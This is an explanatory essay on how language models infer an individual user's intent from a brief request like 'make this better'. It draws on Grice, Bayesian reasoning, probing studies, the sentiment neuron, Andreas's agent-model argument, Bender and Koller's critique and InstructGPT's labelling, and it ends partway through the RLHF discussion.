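# How language models infer what a particular user wants from a short prompt

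## What it means to infer one person's intent

Suppose two people each give a language model a cover letter with the same three-word request, "make this better". One is sick of her letter and wants it completely rewritten. The other has worked on his for a week, likes it, and wants only proofreading. A full rewrite would please her and annoy him. Because the requests are identical, the model has to infer what each person wants from the drafts, or from what it has learned about people who make such requests.

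A model could try to infer three things about a user: who she is, what she intends, and what she generally prefers. Her draft may show that she is a nurse, or that English is her second language. Inferring traits, identity or goals from text alone is called writer inference. Her intent is what she is trying to bring about by sending this message. Her standing preferences are what she likes in general, such as short sentences.

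A user's occupation, usual preferences and current intent are different things, and a model can know one without knowing the others. Many nurses want proofreading, but knowing that a user is a nurse doesn't establish what she wants tonight. A man who normally hates other people editing his prose may want exactly that an hour before a deadline. The instruction "fix the typos only" makes the intent clear even if the model knows nothing else about the writer. Even a model that got all three right might return the wrong kind of edit, because inferring an intent and acting on it are separate steps.

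Inferring a person's intent is hardest with minimal context, when the model has only a single message, a short text, or a few choices between options, and no stored history of them. (Context is all the text a model can use when it produces the next piece of text.) An assistant that has only one cover letter can't look up how the person reacted to the last rewrite, as it could with a year of their conversations on file.

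### What the model does with the text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a vast collection of writing. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. The argument that predicting text requires modelling its writer starts from the fact that the next word depends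 partly on who is writing.

A base model is a language model trained only to continue documents. Given "make this better" and a draft, it may produce anything that plausibly follows those words on a web page, such as an editor's reply, a second request, or a complaint from another forum member. An assistant model is a base model trained further to answer users helpfully, so it treats the message as a request to fulfill. It has to satisfy a particular user while knowing almost nothing about them.

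### What is said and what is meant

Philosophers of language worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed. In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice objected that theories explaining meaning by a sign's usual causes and effects left out what a particular speaker means on a particular occasion, which may differ from the standard meaning. He proposed, roughly, that to mean something is to intend to produce an effect in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. On this account, understanding someone involves working out what they intend.

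In his account, hearers presume that a speaker intends what the words normally convey, unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. When two readings compete, hearers choose the one that fits the speaker's obvious purpose. For example, if a man at a fire calls for a "pump", they infer that he wants one to put out the fire, not a bicycle pump.

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implies by saying it. For example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker implies something about the friend without saying it, perhaps that he is the sort to be tempted. Everyday requests also rely on this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives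 the example of "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question but which people answer by closing the door.

Grice held that a hearer works out the unstated part from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, the context, and background knowledge. The hearer also relies on both parties having all of this available and knowing or assuming that they do. A model that receives the cover letter has the words, the draft and much general background knowledge. But it has very little of the background two colleagues share, and the sender cannot be sure what it knows.

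The intent an assistant has to infer is broader than what Grice called meaning. Grice counted only a speaker's primary intention as part of what the speaker means. If a user wants a better letter so that she gets a job, getting the job is a further effect and falls outside the meaning of her message. It is still part of her intent, and an elegant rewrite that drops her qualifications would fail her. Grice also allowed that in a few difficult cases, people who explain afterwards what they meant are deciding it rather than remembering it. His example was a philosopher asked about an unclear passage in his own work. Someone who types three words above a draft may be in a similar position, with no finished intent to infer until they see a first attempt.

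### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

"Make this better" has one meaning but leaves open what would count as better. It is therefore not ambiguous in the strict sense, which requires more than one meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). Similarly, a man with three sisters who says he will visit "one of my sisters" leaves open which one, but the phrase has a single clear meaning. "I ordered filet mignon" also does not specify cooked or raw. The customer will complain about raw meat in a restaurant but not at a butcher's, though the words mean the same in both places. In everyday speech, according to the entry, people use "ambiguity" for both multiple meanings and missing details.

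A request about the letter such as "delete the old comments and footnotes" is ambiguous, because it could mean deleting all the footnotes or only the old ones. "Make this better" is underspecified. It clearly means to improve the draft, but it leaves out how far to go and by what standard, which the model needs to know to satisfy the person.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) formalize the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification in *QuestBench*, a test of whether models can pick the right question to ask. They split answering into two stages, first translating the words into a problem with variables, constraints and a target value, then solving it. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when several different problems fit the same words. Underspecification arises in the second, when the problem is settled but the known values and constraints do not determine the target. In their example,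 Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many are left. The equation is y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1, but x₀ is unknown, so reasoning alone cannot produce y. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark built on long tasks, makes the same distinction and adds a practical test, which classes a missing detail as outcome-critical if agents consistently fail without it. Many omissions are harmless, such as the font, which neither sender mentioned.

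Authors disagree about what is missing from an underspecified request. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, say it is information about the case and treat the user's intent as clear. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, count intent among the things that can be missing. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, which might mean paying it, rejecting it or passing it on. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) goes further and counts ambiguity, where words have several possible meanings or referents, as one type of underspecification.

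The usage of She and colleagues suits the cover letters best, because the standard for "better" depends on what the sender has in mind, whereas somebody could count Janet's eggs. She and colleagues tie underspecification to context as well as wording, so the same three words are well specified if the sender wrote "the content is final" a line earlier.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied what real users leave out. The team logged two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long cited reports. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained information missing from the first. It added scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of those 176 pairs, technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%, and some queries added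 more than one of these. The 176 of 203 is not a general rate of omission, because the team kept only conversations in which the researcher had reworded the query after seeing an answer. The researchers may also have realised they wanted some of the added information only when they read that answer.

### The typical sender and this one

When a request leaves something out, a model can expect the user to want what most people want. This expectation, before any evidence about the individual, is the population prior. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change it. After a cue, the odds that the user wants one thing rather than another equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times as common the cue is among people who want the first as among people who want the second.

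The following figures are invented. Of all people who send a cover letter with "make this better", 60% want proofreading and 40% want a rewrite, so the odds of a rewrite are 40:60. Now suppose that unfinished sentences in the draft are three times as common among people who want a rewrite. For a sender whose draft has them,

odds of a rewrite = (40 : 60) × 3 = 120 : 60, or 2 to 1,

and the probability of a rewrite is 120/180, about 67%. The typical sender wants proofreading. This one probably wants a rewrite, though a third of the people with such drafts do not.

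The cue may add little to a model's overall score. Suppose that 40 of 100 senders want a rewrite and 60 want proofreading, and that 30% of the first group and 10% of the second leave sentences unfinished. Then 12 people who want a rewrite and 6 who want proofreading leave sentences unfinished. A model that proofreads every letter satisfies 60 senders without inferring anything about any of them. A model that rewrites the letters with unfinished sentences and proofreads the rest satisfies 66, made up of 12 who wanted a rewrite and 54 who wanted proofreading. Someone who saw only the totals would have trouble telling whether the second model used the cue or scored slightly higher by chance.

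A correct answer to a common request may come from the population prior alone, so it does not show that the model has modelled an individual. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), leaving different subsets out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. The team suggested that this was probably because nearly everyone wants these things and training has built them in. The share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

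This experiment had no individual user for a model to understand, even though meeting an unstated wish looks like understanding. The requirements came from existing prompts and a model's suggestions, and were kept if at least one of three annotators thought them important. The defaults also changed between versions of the same model. When the prompt did not ask for skimmable output, the August 2024 release of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May release, although what people wanted had not changed.

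A similar effect appears in medical questions when a model is missing facts rather than the user's wishes. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized open model multiple-choice questions about patients, withheld most of the case details, and didn't let it ask for them. It still chose correctly 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full details. Part of that is fair inference from the symptoms it did see. But a score near 60% is weak evidence of whether a model has the information it needs.

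A reply can be well supported and still not give the user what they wanted if the model's prior is wrong for that person. Wen and colleagues removed or blurred details in research questions, then scored agents' answers against the original, detailed versions. The answers met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as reliably as before. The agents' searches also relied less on the user's words and more on terms that did not appear in the query, earlier searches or retrieved documents. The team attributed those terms to priors learned in training by elimination, so the evidence for this mechanism is indirect, but it fits the drop in scores.

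A better test gives no advantage to guessing the most common answer. Huang and colleagues did this with families of problems that start from the same information and differ only in the hidden answer. An equivalent test for intent would pair senders who make the same request but want different things, and whose drafts contain some trace of the difference. A model that always proofreads would then score 50%, however common it is to want proofreading. With the invented figures above, going by the unfinished sentences would score 60%.

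A language model's "user model" is the information about the current user that it holds in its internal states or can state as a guess. Researchers can also look for this information inside the language model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. Researchers gather activations h from many texts with known labels, here "wants a rewrite" or "wants proofreading", and find weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with the label. However, the probe may have picked up something else that correlates with the label, such as the length of the draft, and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

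Steering tests whether a direction in the model's activations can affect its output. Researchers add a chosen direction v to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding a "wants a rewrite" direction makes the model rewrite a letter that it would otherwise have proofread, that direction can influence what the model does. But strong steering can produce activations that no real text would, so the effect need not match what happens without steering. Researchers can also mistake the population prior for an inference about one user. A probe that reads "proofreading" for every cover letter has found the model's default. Evidence of a user model requires the reading to differ between one user's letter and another's.

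## The argument that predicting text requires modelling its writer, 2017 to 2022

After "I bought this kettle in March and it", a review is more likely to continue with "still" if the reviewer is pleased, and with "stopped" if the kettle broke. The earlier text may contain clues about which is true, and a model that uses them will predict better. Training rewards better prediction, so it should push a model to infer whatever it can about the writer. Between 2017 and 2022 several researchers made versions of this argument, and some tested it on small models.

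### Prediction as a weighted sum over writers

Suppose that any of a population of writers could have produced a text. By the rules of probability,

p(next | context) = Σ p(writer | context) × p(next | writer, context),

where the sum runs over all the writers. Each writer contributes a prediction of the next token, and the weight on that prediction is the probability that this writer produced the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same formula for any latent variable, meaning anything that shapes a text without appearing in it. The paper labels the weights "infer latent" and the separate predictions "condition on the latent". A model could do one well and the other badly. It might recognise a disappointed reviewer and still have a poor idea of what disappointed reviewers write.

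In an example with invented figures, half of all reviewers are pleased and half are disappointed. After the words about the kettle, a pleased reviewer writes "still" 30% of the time and a disappointed one 10% of the time, so the best prediction is 20%. If the review opened with "Sadly", and 90% of reviewers who open that way are disappointed, the prediction becomes 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. Here, "Sadly" changes the prediction only by making it more likely that the reviewer is disappointed.

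How much is it worth to know the writer? If someone told the model who was writing, its expected log loss on the next token would fall by

E[log p(next | writer, context) − log p(next | context)] = I(next ; writer | context).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information knowing the writer adds about the next token beyond what the context already provides. It is never negative, and it is zero when every writer who might have produced the context would continue it with the same probabilities.

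Nobody tells a model who the writer is during training, so it can achieve only the part of this reduction in loss that the context allows. It does this by weighting the writers according to the text so far rather than how common they are in general. The formula doesn't require the model to hold a list of writers, or anything resembling one. Any computation that produces the same predictions gets the same loss, so the argument shows what a good model predicts but not how it computes those predictions.

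### The sentiment neuron

An early experiment produced a result close to what one would expect from the argument. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without their star ratings. The network was a type of LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers as its only memory of what it has read. This one read one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated a list of 4,096 numbers, and predicted the next byte.

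The team then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's 4,096 numbers. They checked which numbers the classifier relied on and found one that tracked sentiment by itself. A threshold on this number alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096. Almost all of the network's information about sentiment was therefore in one number, although the team had not trained the network to detect sentiment.

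Changing the number also changed what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the network generated reviews full of recommendations, and at the negative extreme it generated complaints. Some of the negative reviews still included praise, which the team thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

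"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017) calls it an open question why the network isolated sentiment so cleanly. It suggests that sentiment helps a great deal in predicting a review's text because it is a large part of any review. This is the previous section's argument applied to one trait.

The result doesn't establish that the network modelled a person. The number was a running estimate of sentiment that rose and fell within a review, so a reviewer who loved a camera's lens and hated its strap would have moved it in both directions. It tracked the attitude the text expressed towards one product. That attitude is part of what the writer was trying to communicate, but it doesn't include who she was or what she generally liked.

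### In-context learning as inference about a hidden cause

By 2020, researchers had noticed that large language models could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "Polish". This ability was puzzling because no one had trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples, and such lists don't look much like ordinary writing.

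Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the ability comes from predicting documents that hang together over many sentences. A short biography on Wikipedia tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict its later sentences well, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what sort of document it is reading. The team called the hidden factor a concept, and wrote the prediction as

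p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

This has the same form as the sum over writers, but with concepts in place of writers and an integral in place of the sum, since concepts may vary continuously. When a prompt lists several people and their nationalities, the examples share a concept that the model can use to complete the last line.

The team proved that, in an idealised setting, the correct concept becomes the most probable as examples accumulate. The less probable an example is under a rival concept than under the correct one, the more it lowers the rival's odds. If every example is half as probable under the rival, ten examples cut its odds by a factor of about 1,000. However, the prompt jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies don't do, and such jumps can mislead the inference. The proof therefore requires the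 evidence in each example to outweigh the error from the jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence.

To test this, Xie and colleagues built an artificial language with five concepts and generated 1,000 documents from them, about 10 million tokens. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits tokens. Small models trained on these documents learned from examples in a prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples did not help a model trained on only one concept, which had nothing to infer, or a model trained on random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens. Models also failed to learn from examples in a prompt when the prompt came from a concept absent from training.

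In one comparison from the results, a 12-layer transformer (the design behind GPT-3) and an LSTM with a third as many parameters had nearly the same loss on new documents, 1.33 and 1.35. But on prompts with 64 examples, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%. This weakens the link between prediction and inference, because a low average loss on ordinary documents is not enough to show that a model can use the clues in an unusual prompt to infer what lies behind it.

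None of the artificial documents had a writer, and a concept can be a topic, a format or a person. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) says that any hidden information that helps can count as a concept, and lists how models acquire concepts from their training text as an open problem. This broad definition lets the account cover writers, but it also means that evidence for the account isn't yet evidence that a model infers anything about people.

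### Simulators

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, a researcher writing as janus published *Simulators*, an essay about what kind of thing a model like GPT-3 is. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, earlier writers on AI safety had mostly imagined agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions, and janus argued that GPT was none of these.

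The essay starts from the training objective, which gives the best possible score to a model that treats its training text as a prior and updates on the prompt by Bayes' rule. Sampling from such a model one token at a time produces a process that follows the patterns in the training text. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its output simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern how a person behaves without sharing that person's goals.

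One consequence, which janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor therefore doesn't necessarily simulate better writers. A base model that correctly infers that a cover letter's author writes badly should continue the letter badly, because the most accurate continuation of clumsy text is probably clumsy too. Similarly, if the writer is likely to be wrong about something, the model lowers its loss by being wrong in the same way.

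The essay also criticizes the simplest reading of the mixture formula, in which the prompt selects one of the writers in the training data. Most sensible prompts never appeared in training. Words can form an enormous number of descriptions, and a model that has learned how they combine can continue text from a person who has never existed or been written about. The prompt also grows with each generated token, so the selection keeps changing. And in a story, the character who is speaking has different intentions from the author, who may want the villain's plan to fail.

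These are reasonable points, though janus supports them with reasoning and examples instead of controlled experiments. The claim about new writers is also at odds with the failure on unseen concepts in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. The claim and the result may both hold, because real language has reusable parts that five random processes lack. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might cope with an unfamiliar concept if it could split the concept into familiar components, such as a known subject in a known form. We would have to test a given model to find out whether it can do this for an unfamiliar writer.

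### Andreas's two claims

Andreas (2022) made the argument most explicitly in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claimed that language models of the time, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. He also claimed that these representations then affect what the model predicts, the way a person's state of mind affects what they write.

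He took the terms from the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987. In that model, an agent has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. From these it forms intentions, which lead to actions. Some intentions are communicative: the agent wants to convey something to others so that they will act in ways that serve its desires. Andreas described the production of a body of text in three steps:

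1. draw a writer with beliefs B and desires D from a population;
2. the writer forms an intention I, with probability p(I | B, D);
3. the writer produces an utterance U, with probability p(U | I).

A language model is trained only on the utterances, so it has to learn the other variables, if it learns them at all, from the patterns they leave in the text. Andreas gives the example of a text beginning "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few people believe this. To continue the text plausibly, a model needs information about what else someone with that belief would believe, which general knowledge about root vegetables doesn't provide.

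In this three-step account, beliefs and desires are harder to recover than intentions because they affect the text only through the intention, and different combinations of them can lead to the same intention. A person might ask for a shorter letter because he thinks recruiters are impatient, or because he finds long letters pompous. Andreas acknowledges that the account is a simplification, since some text comes from automated processes and some people write without any particular intention to communicate.

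### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas invented an encyclopedia to show how a model could learn about authors without being told about them. It has three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including any contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists statements which that author believes.

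Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements, and trained an LSTM to predict them without labels showing which type of author had written each article. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but each article by an A-type or B-type author is consistent with a single set of beliefs. A model that infers the author's type from the opening statements can therefore predict the later ones better.

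The trained model appeared to do this. Of the new articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on articles not used to train the probe. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the model produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

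Is 98% a good score? Andreas doesn't say what an ideal reader could achieve, but under some added assumptions it is easy to calculate. The calculation below is not his. It assumes that the two sets of statements are the same size and have nothing in common, and that O-type authors draw half their statements from each. (Andreas requires only that the sets differ.)

Before the first statement, each type has probability 1/3, and the next statement is equally likely to come from either set. The uncertainty about that choice is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Suppose the first statement is an A-statement. This rules out B-type authors. A-type authors always write A-statements and O-type authors do so half the time, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of type A, a probability of 2/3. The probability that the next statement is also an A-statement is

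2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6,

and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.65. The table continues the calculation for an article that has contained only A-statements so far.

| A-statements so far | Probability of type A | Probability that the next is an A-statement | Uncertainty about the choice of set (bits) | Further saving if told the author's type (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
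| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 65/66 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last column is the conditional mutual information introduced at the start of the argument. It shrinks as the article goes on because the earlier text already contains most of the available information about the author.

After five statements, an ideal reader is wrong only when an O-type author happens to have written all five from the same set. The probability of that is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and a third of authors are O-type, so the ideal reader is wrong 1/48 of the time and the best possible accuracy is about 97.9%. Under these assumptions, the model's state contained practically all the information about the author's type that five statements can provide.

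The experiment is less conclusive about the form that information took. An author's type affects the text only through the choice between A-statements and B-statements, so a model that only tracked which kinds of statement it had read would contain enough information for the probe to work. Similarly, starting the model from the average A-type state may have had the same effect as having it read a few A-statements first. For predicting this encyclopedia, keeping such a record is equivalent to inferring a type of author. The result still shows that training on text alone can produce a state that works like an inference about the author, and that this state affects what the model writes.

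Andreas took his evidence about models trained on real text from earlier studies. He treated the sentiment neuron as a representation of an intention to express a positive or negative attitude. As evidence that models represent beliefs, he cited an experiment with text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures, in which probes recovered the state of objects, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited a model's activations so that a full beaker became an empty one, the model stopped generating instructions to pour from it. This is good evidence that the models kept track of a situation, but weaker evidence that they modelled someone's beliefs, because in these texts the writer's beliefs about the beaker are usually true.

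For desires, Andreas used a set of questions that people on the internet tend to answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories about unrelated subjects. The conspiracy theories are the better test of inference, because the model had to generalise from what the writer had said on other subjects, whereas the writer's wish to be truthful was said outright in the professor prompt. Andreas presented all of these results as narrow successes, and pointed out that 42% of the answers were wrong even with the professor prompt.

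### Do writers differ enough for it to matter?

The argument depends on writers differing in which words they use next. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, measured this for eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They trained a separate small model with the GPT-2 design from scratch on each novelist's books, using 643,041 tokens per model. They then compared how well the eight models predicted a book left out of the training data, and repeated the procedure ten times with different random choices.

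In every case, the model with the lowest loss on a book was its author's own, so choosing the author whose model predicted the book best gave the right answer. The team also applied the method to the fifteenth *Oz* book, which its publisher had credited to L. Frank Baum but which scholars now attribute to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Thompson's model predicted it better than Baum's did.

Some of this could come from subject matter, since a model trained on *Moby-Dick* has learned a lot about whales. Stropkay and colleagues tested this by training new sets of models on altered texts. With only the content words left in place, the models reliably picked up the patterns of six of the eight authors. With only function words such as "the" and "of", they did so for five, and with each word replaced by its part of speech, they did so for three. So vocabulary and subject matter contribute, but function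 words, which writers use whatever their subject, also carry information about who is writing.

This supports the premise that knowing the writer reduces the loss. It doesn't show that a general model infers who the writer is, because each of these models was trained on only one writer. The conditions were also easier than those of a short prompt. Each model's training data was equivalent to several novels by its writer, and the team averaged the losses over whole books in passages of 1,024 tokens. The experiment didn't test whether a general model can name the author of a short text.

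### What prediction does not reward

The formula for the reduction in loss also limits the argument. If a trait makes no difference to the next token, inferring it doesn't reduce the loss, so training doesn't push a model to do so. This is true of a reviewer's eye colour, and of many facts about what people want, if they rarely affect what people write. Which traits are useful also depends on the training text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on product reviews, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Its accuracy improved by little more than one percentage point as they increased the number of labelled examples ten-thousandfold. They suggested that this was partly because hospitality, location and atmosphere matter in reviews of businesses but hardly come up in reviews of products. Inferring what a reviewer thinks of the service helps to predict a restaurant review, but it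 would not have helped the network predict its training text.

A group may also serve as well as an individual. If two writers would continue a text with the same probabilities, their terms in the sum combine into one:

[p(writer 1 | context) + p(writer 2 | context)] × p(next | either, context).

A model doesn't predict text any better by distinguishing between writers who would write the same things. The encyclopedia in "Language Models as Agent Models" (Andreas, 2022) could have had 10,000 authors, one for each article, and the model would still have needed to distinguish only three types of author. A model may predict a nurse's cover letter well by recognising that the writer is a nurse, or only that the writer is applying for a hospital job. Much of what looks like knowledge of one person may be knowledge of a fairly specific group, and it will be wrong wherever that person differs from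 the group.

Models have limited capacity, and training uses it for patterns that greatly reduce prediction loss. If inferring a trait reduces the loss by half a bit on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by only 0.00005 bits per token. Inferring common traits with broad effects, such as sentiment in reviews, reduces it far more than inferring the quirks of a single writer. The argument that predicting text requires modelling its writer is strongest for an ideal predictor with unlimited data. For an actual model, it is a reason to expect some inference about the writer, but it doesn't establish how much or about which traits.

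Finally, some intents leave no trace in the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make this point in a paper that otherwise strengthens the argument. They prove that, under certain conditions, the activations of a model trained to predict the next token are approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

where x is the context, c stands for the hidden variables behind the text, [log p(c | x)] is the list of log probabilities for every value that c can take, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. In other words, the activations contain a linear transformation of what the context implies about the hidden variables. This would help explain why linear probes work as well as they do. But the proof assumes that the model's predictions match the true probabilities, and the approximation holds only to the extent that the text nearly determines the hidden variables.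 Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent or tone may shape a sentence without being visible in it.

Suppose two people send the same draft with the prompt "make this better" but want different things. An ideal predictor would assign the same probabilities to the possible intents for both of them, because the text is identical. It minimizes log loss by getting those probabilities right across everyone who might send that text, and it has no information that would help it guess what one particular sender wants. The writer a base model predicts may also not be the user, since the model may continue the prompt with somebody else's reply.

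### The objection that text alone cannot reveal intent

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), had already argued that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what people mean by it. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Their account of how a listener recovers the intent is close to Grice's. They describe intents as concerning something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that it gives a model too little information to learn the relation.

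Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and, over time, learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well. But when the remaining correspondent sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can offer only the sort of praise that followed similar messages, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller argue that listening for longer would make no difference, since people keep forming new intents about new situations.

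Andreas accepts that language models get no direct evidence of writers' states of mind. He replies that they get no direct evidence of grammar either, but still learn a good deal about it because grammar affects which words appear. Beliefs and intentions also affect which words appear. In his encyclopedia example, the model separated the types of author without labels. He claims only that a language model can predict how a writer's state relates to what the writer produces. This is weaker than the claim Bender and Koller reject, since he doesn't argue that the model as a whole has intentions or understands as humans do.

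The two sides largely use different standards. The encyclopedia model could distinguish an author who holds that cats are mammals from one who doesn't, without any concept of a cat. It had recovered no one's intent by Bender and Koller's definition, but by Andreas's it had recovered something that plays the role of a belief in producing text. Bender and Koller even say that what the octopus learns reflects the two correspondents' intents, and that pretrained models capture a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. The two sides still disagree about how much can be done with that reflection.

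That depends on the request. For the cover letters, the model has to choose between rewriting and proofreading, both of which only change a text. A model that has learned which drafts and requests go with which kinds of revision could choose well without any connection between its words and the world. The objection is stronger when the right response depends on physical facts that neither the request nor the training text describes, as with the sticks and the bear.

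Andreas shares Bender and Koller's doubt about recovering intents from text, at least as a practical matter. He warns that models that learn hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones, and suggests that even a few documents annotated with their writers' beliefs and goals might help. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained purely on text prediction. They allow that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from data that supplements the text, such as a record of whether a listener understood correctly.

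## How assistant training changed whose intent is inferred, from 2022

Training on text rewards a model for inferring who is producing the next token. In collected text, this is often the person who wrote the opening, though some of the text is exchanges between people, such as forum threads. For example, whoever wrote "I bought this kettle in March and it" also wrote the next word of the review. In a chat, the user writes the message and the model writes the reply, so the user no longer produces the next token.

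The user still matters, because a good reply depends on who is asking and why. A helpful forum member who answers "make this better" first forms a view of what the sender wants, or a reading of the request. The best prediction of the answer averages over the possible readings:

p(reply | message) = Σ p(reading | message) × p(reply | reading, message).

This is the earlier sum over writers, with readings in place of writers. But the reading belongs to the person replying, who may be wrong. If that person knows nothing about the sender except the message, then

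I(intent ; reply | message) = 0.

A reply from a stranger who has only the message adds no information about what the sender wanted beyond the message itself. Suppose strangers proofread every cover letter they receive. A model trained on their replies learns to proofread, even if 40% of the senders wanted a rewrite. Colleagues who know the senders would rewrite some letters and proofread others, so their replies would be more informative, though people may want different things from an AI than from a colleague.

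### InstructGPT and its labellers

OpenAI faced this problem when it turned GPT-3, a base model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. To judge the replies, the team hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs.

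Training had three steps. Labellers wrote model replies, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (that is, trained it further), using about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives a reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair of replies, the reward model's loss is

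−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

y_w is the reply the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The difference in scores therefore acts as a prediction of the labeller's choice. A difference of 1.1 means a 75% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring reply. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make the model produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. This general method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

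Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers, who had only the prompt to work from, to do their best to infer what its writer wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts made the data cleaner, but it also removed some of the requests whose intent was hardest to infer, probably including some where the best reply was a clarifying question.

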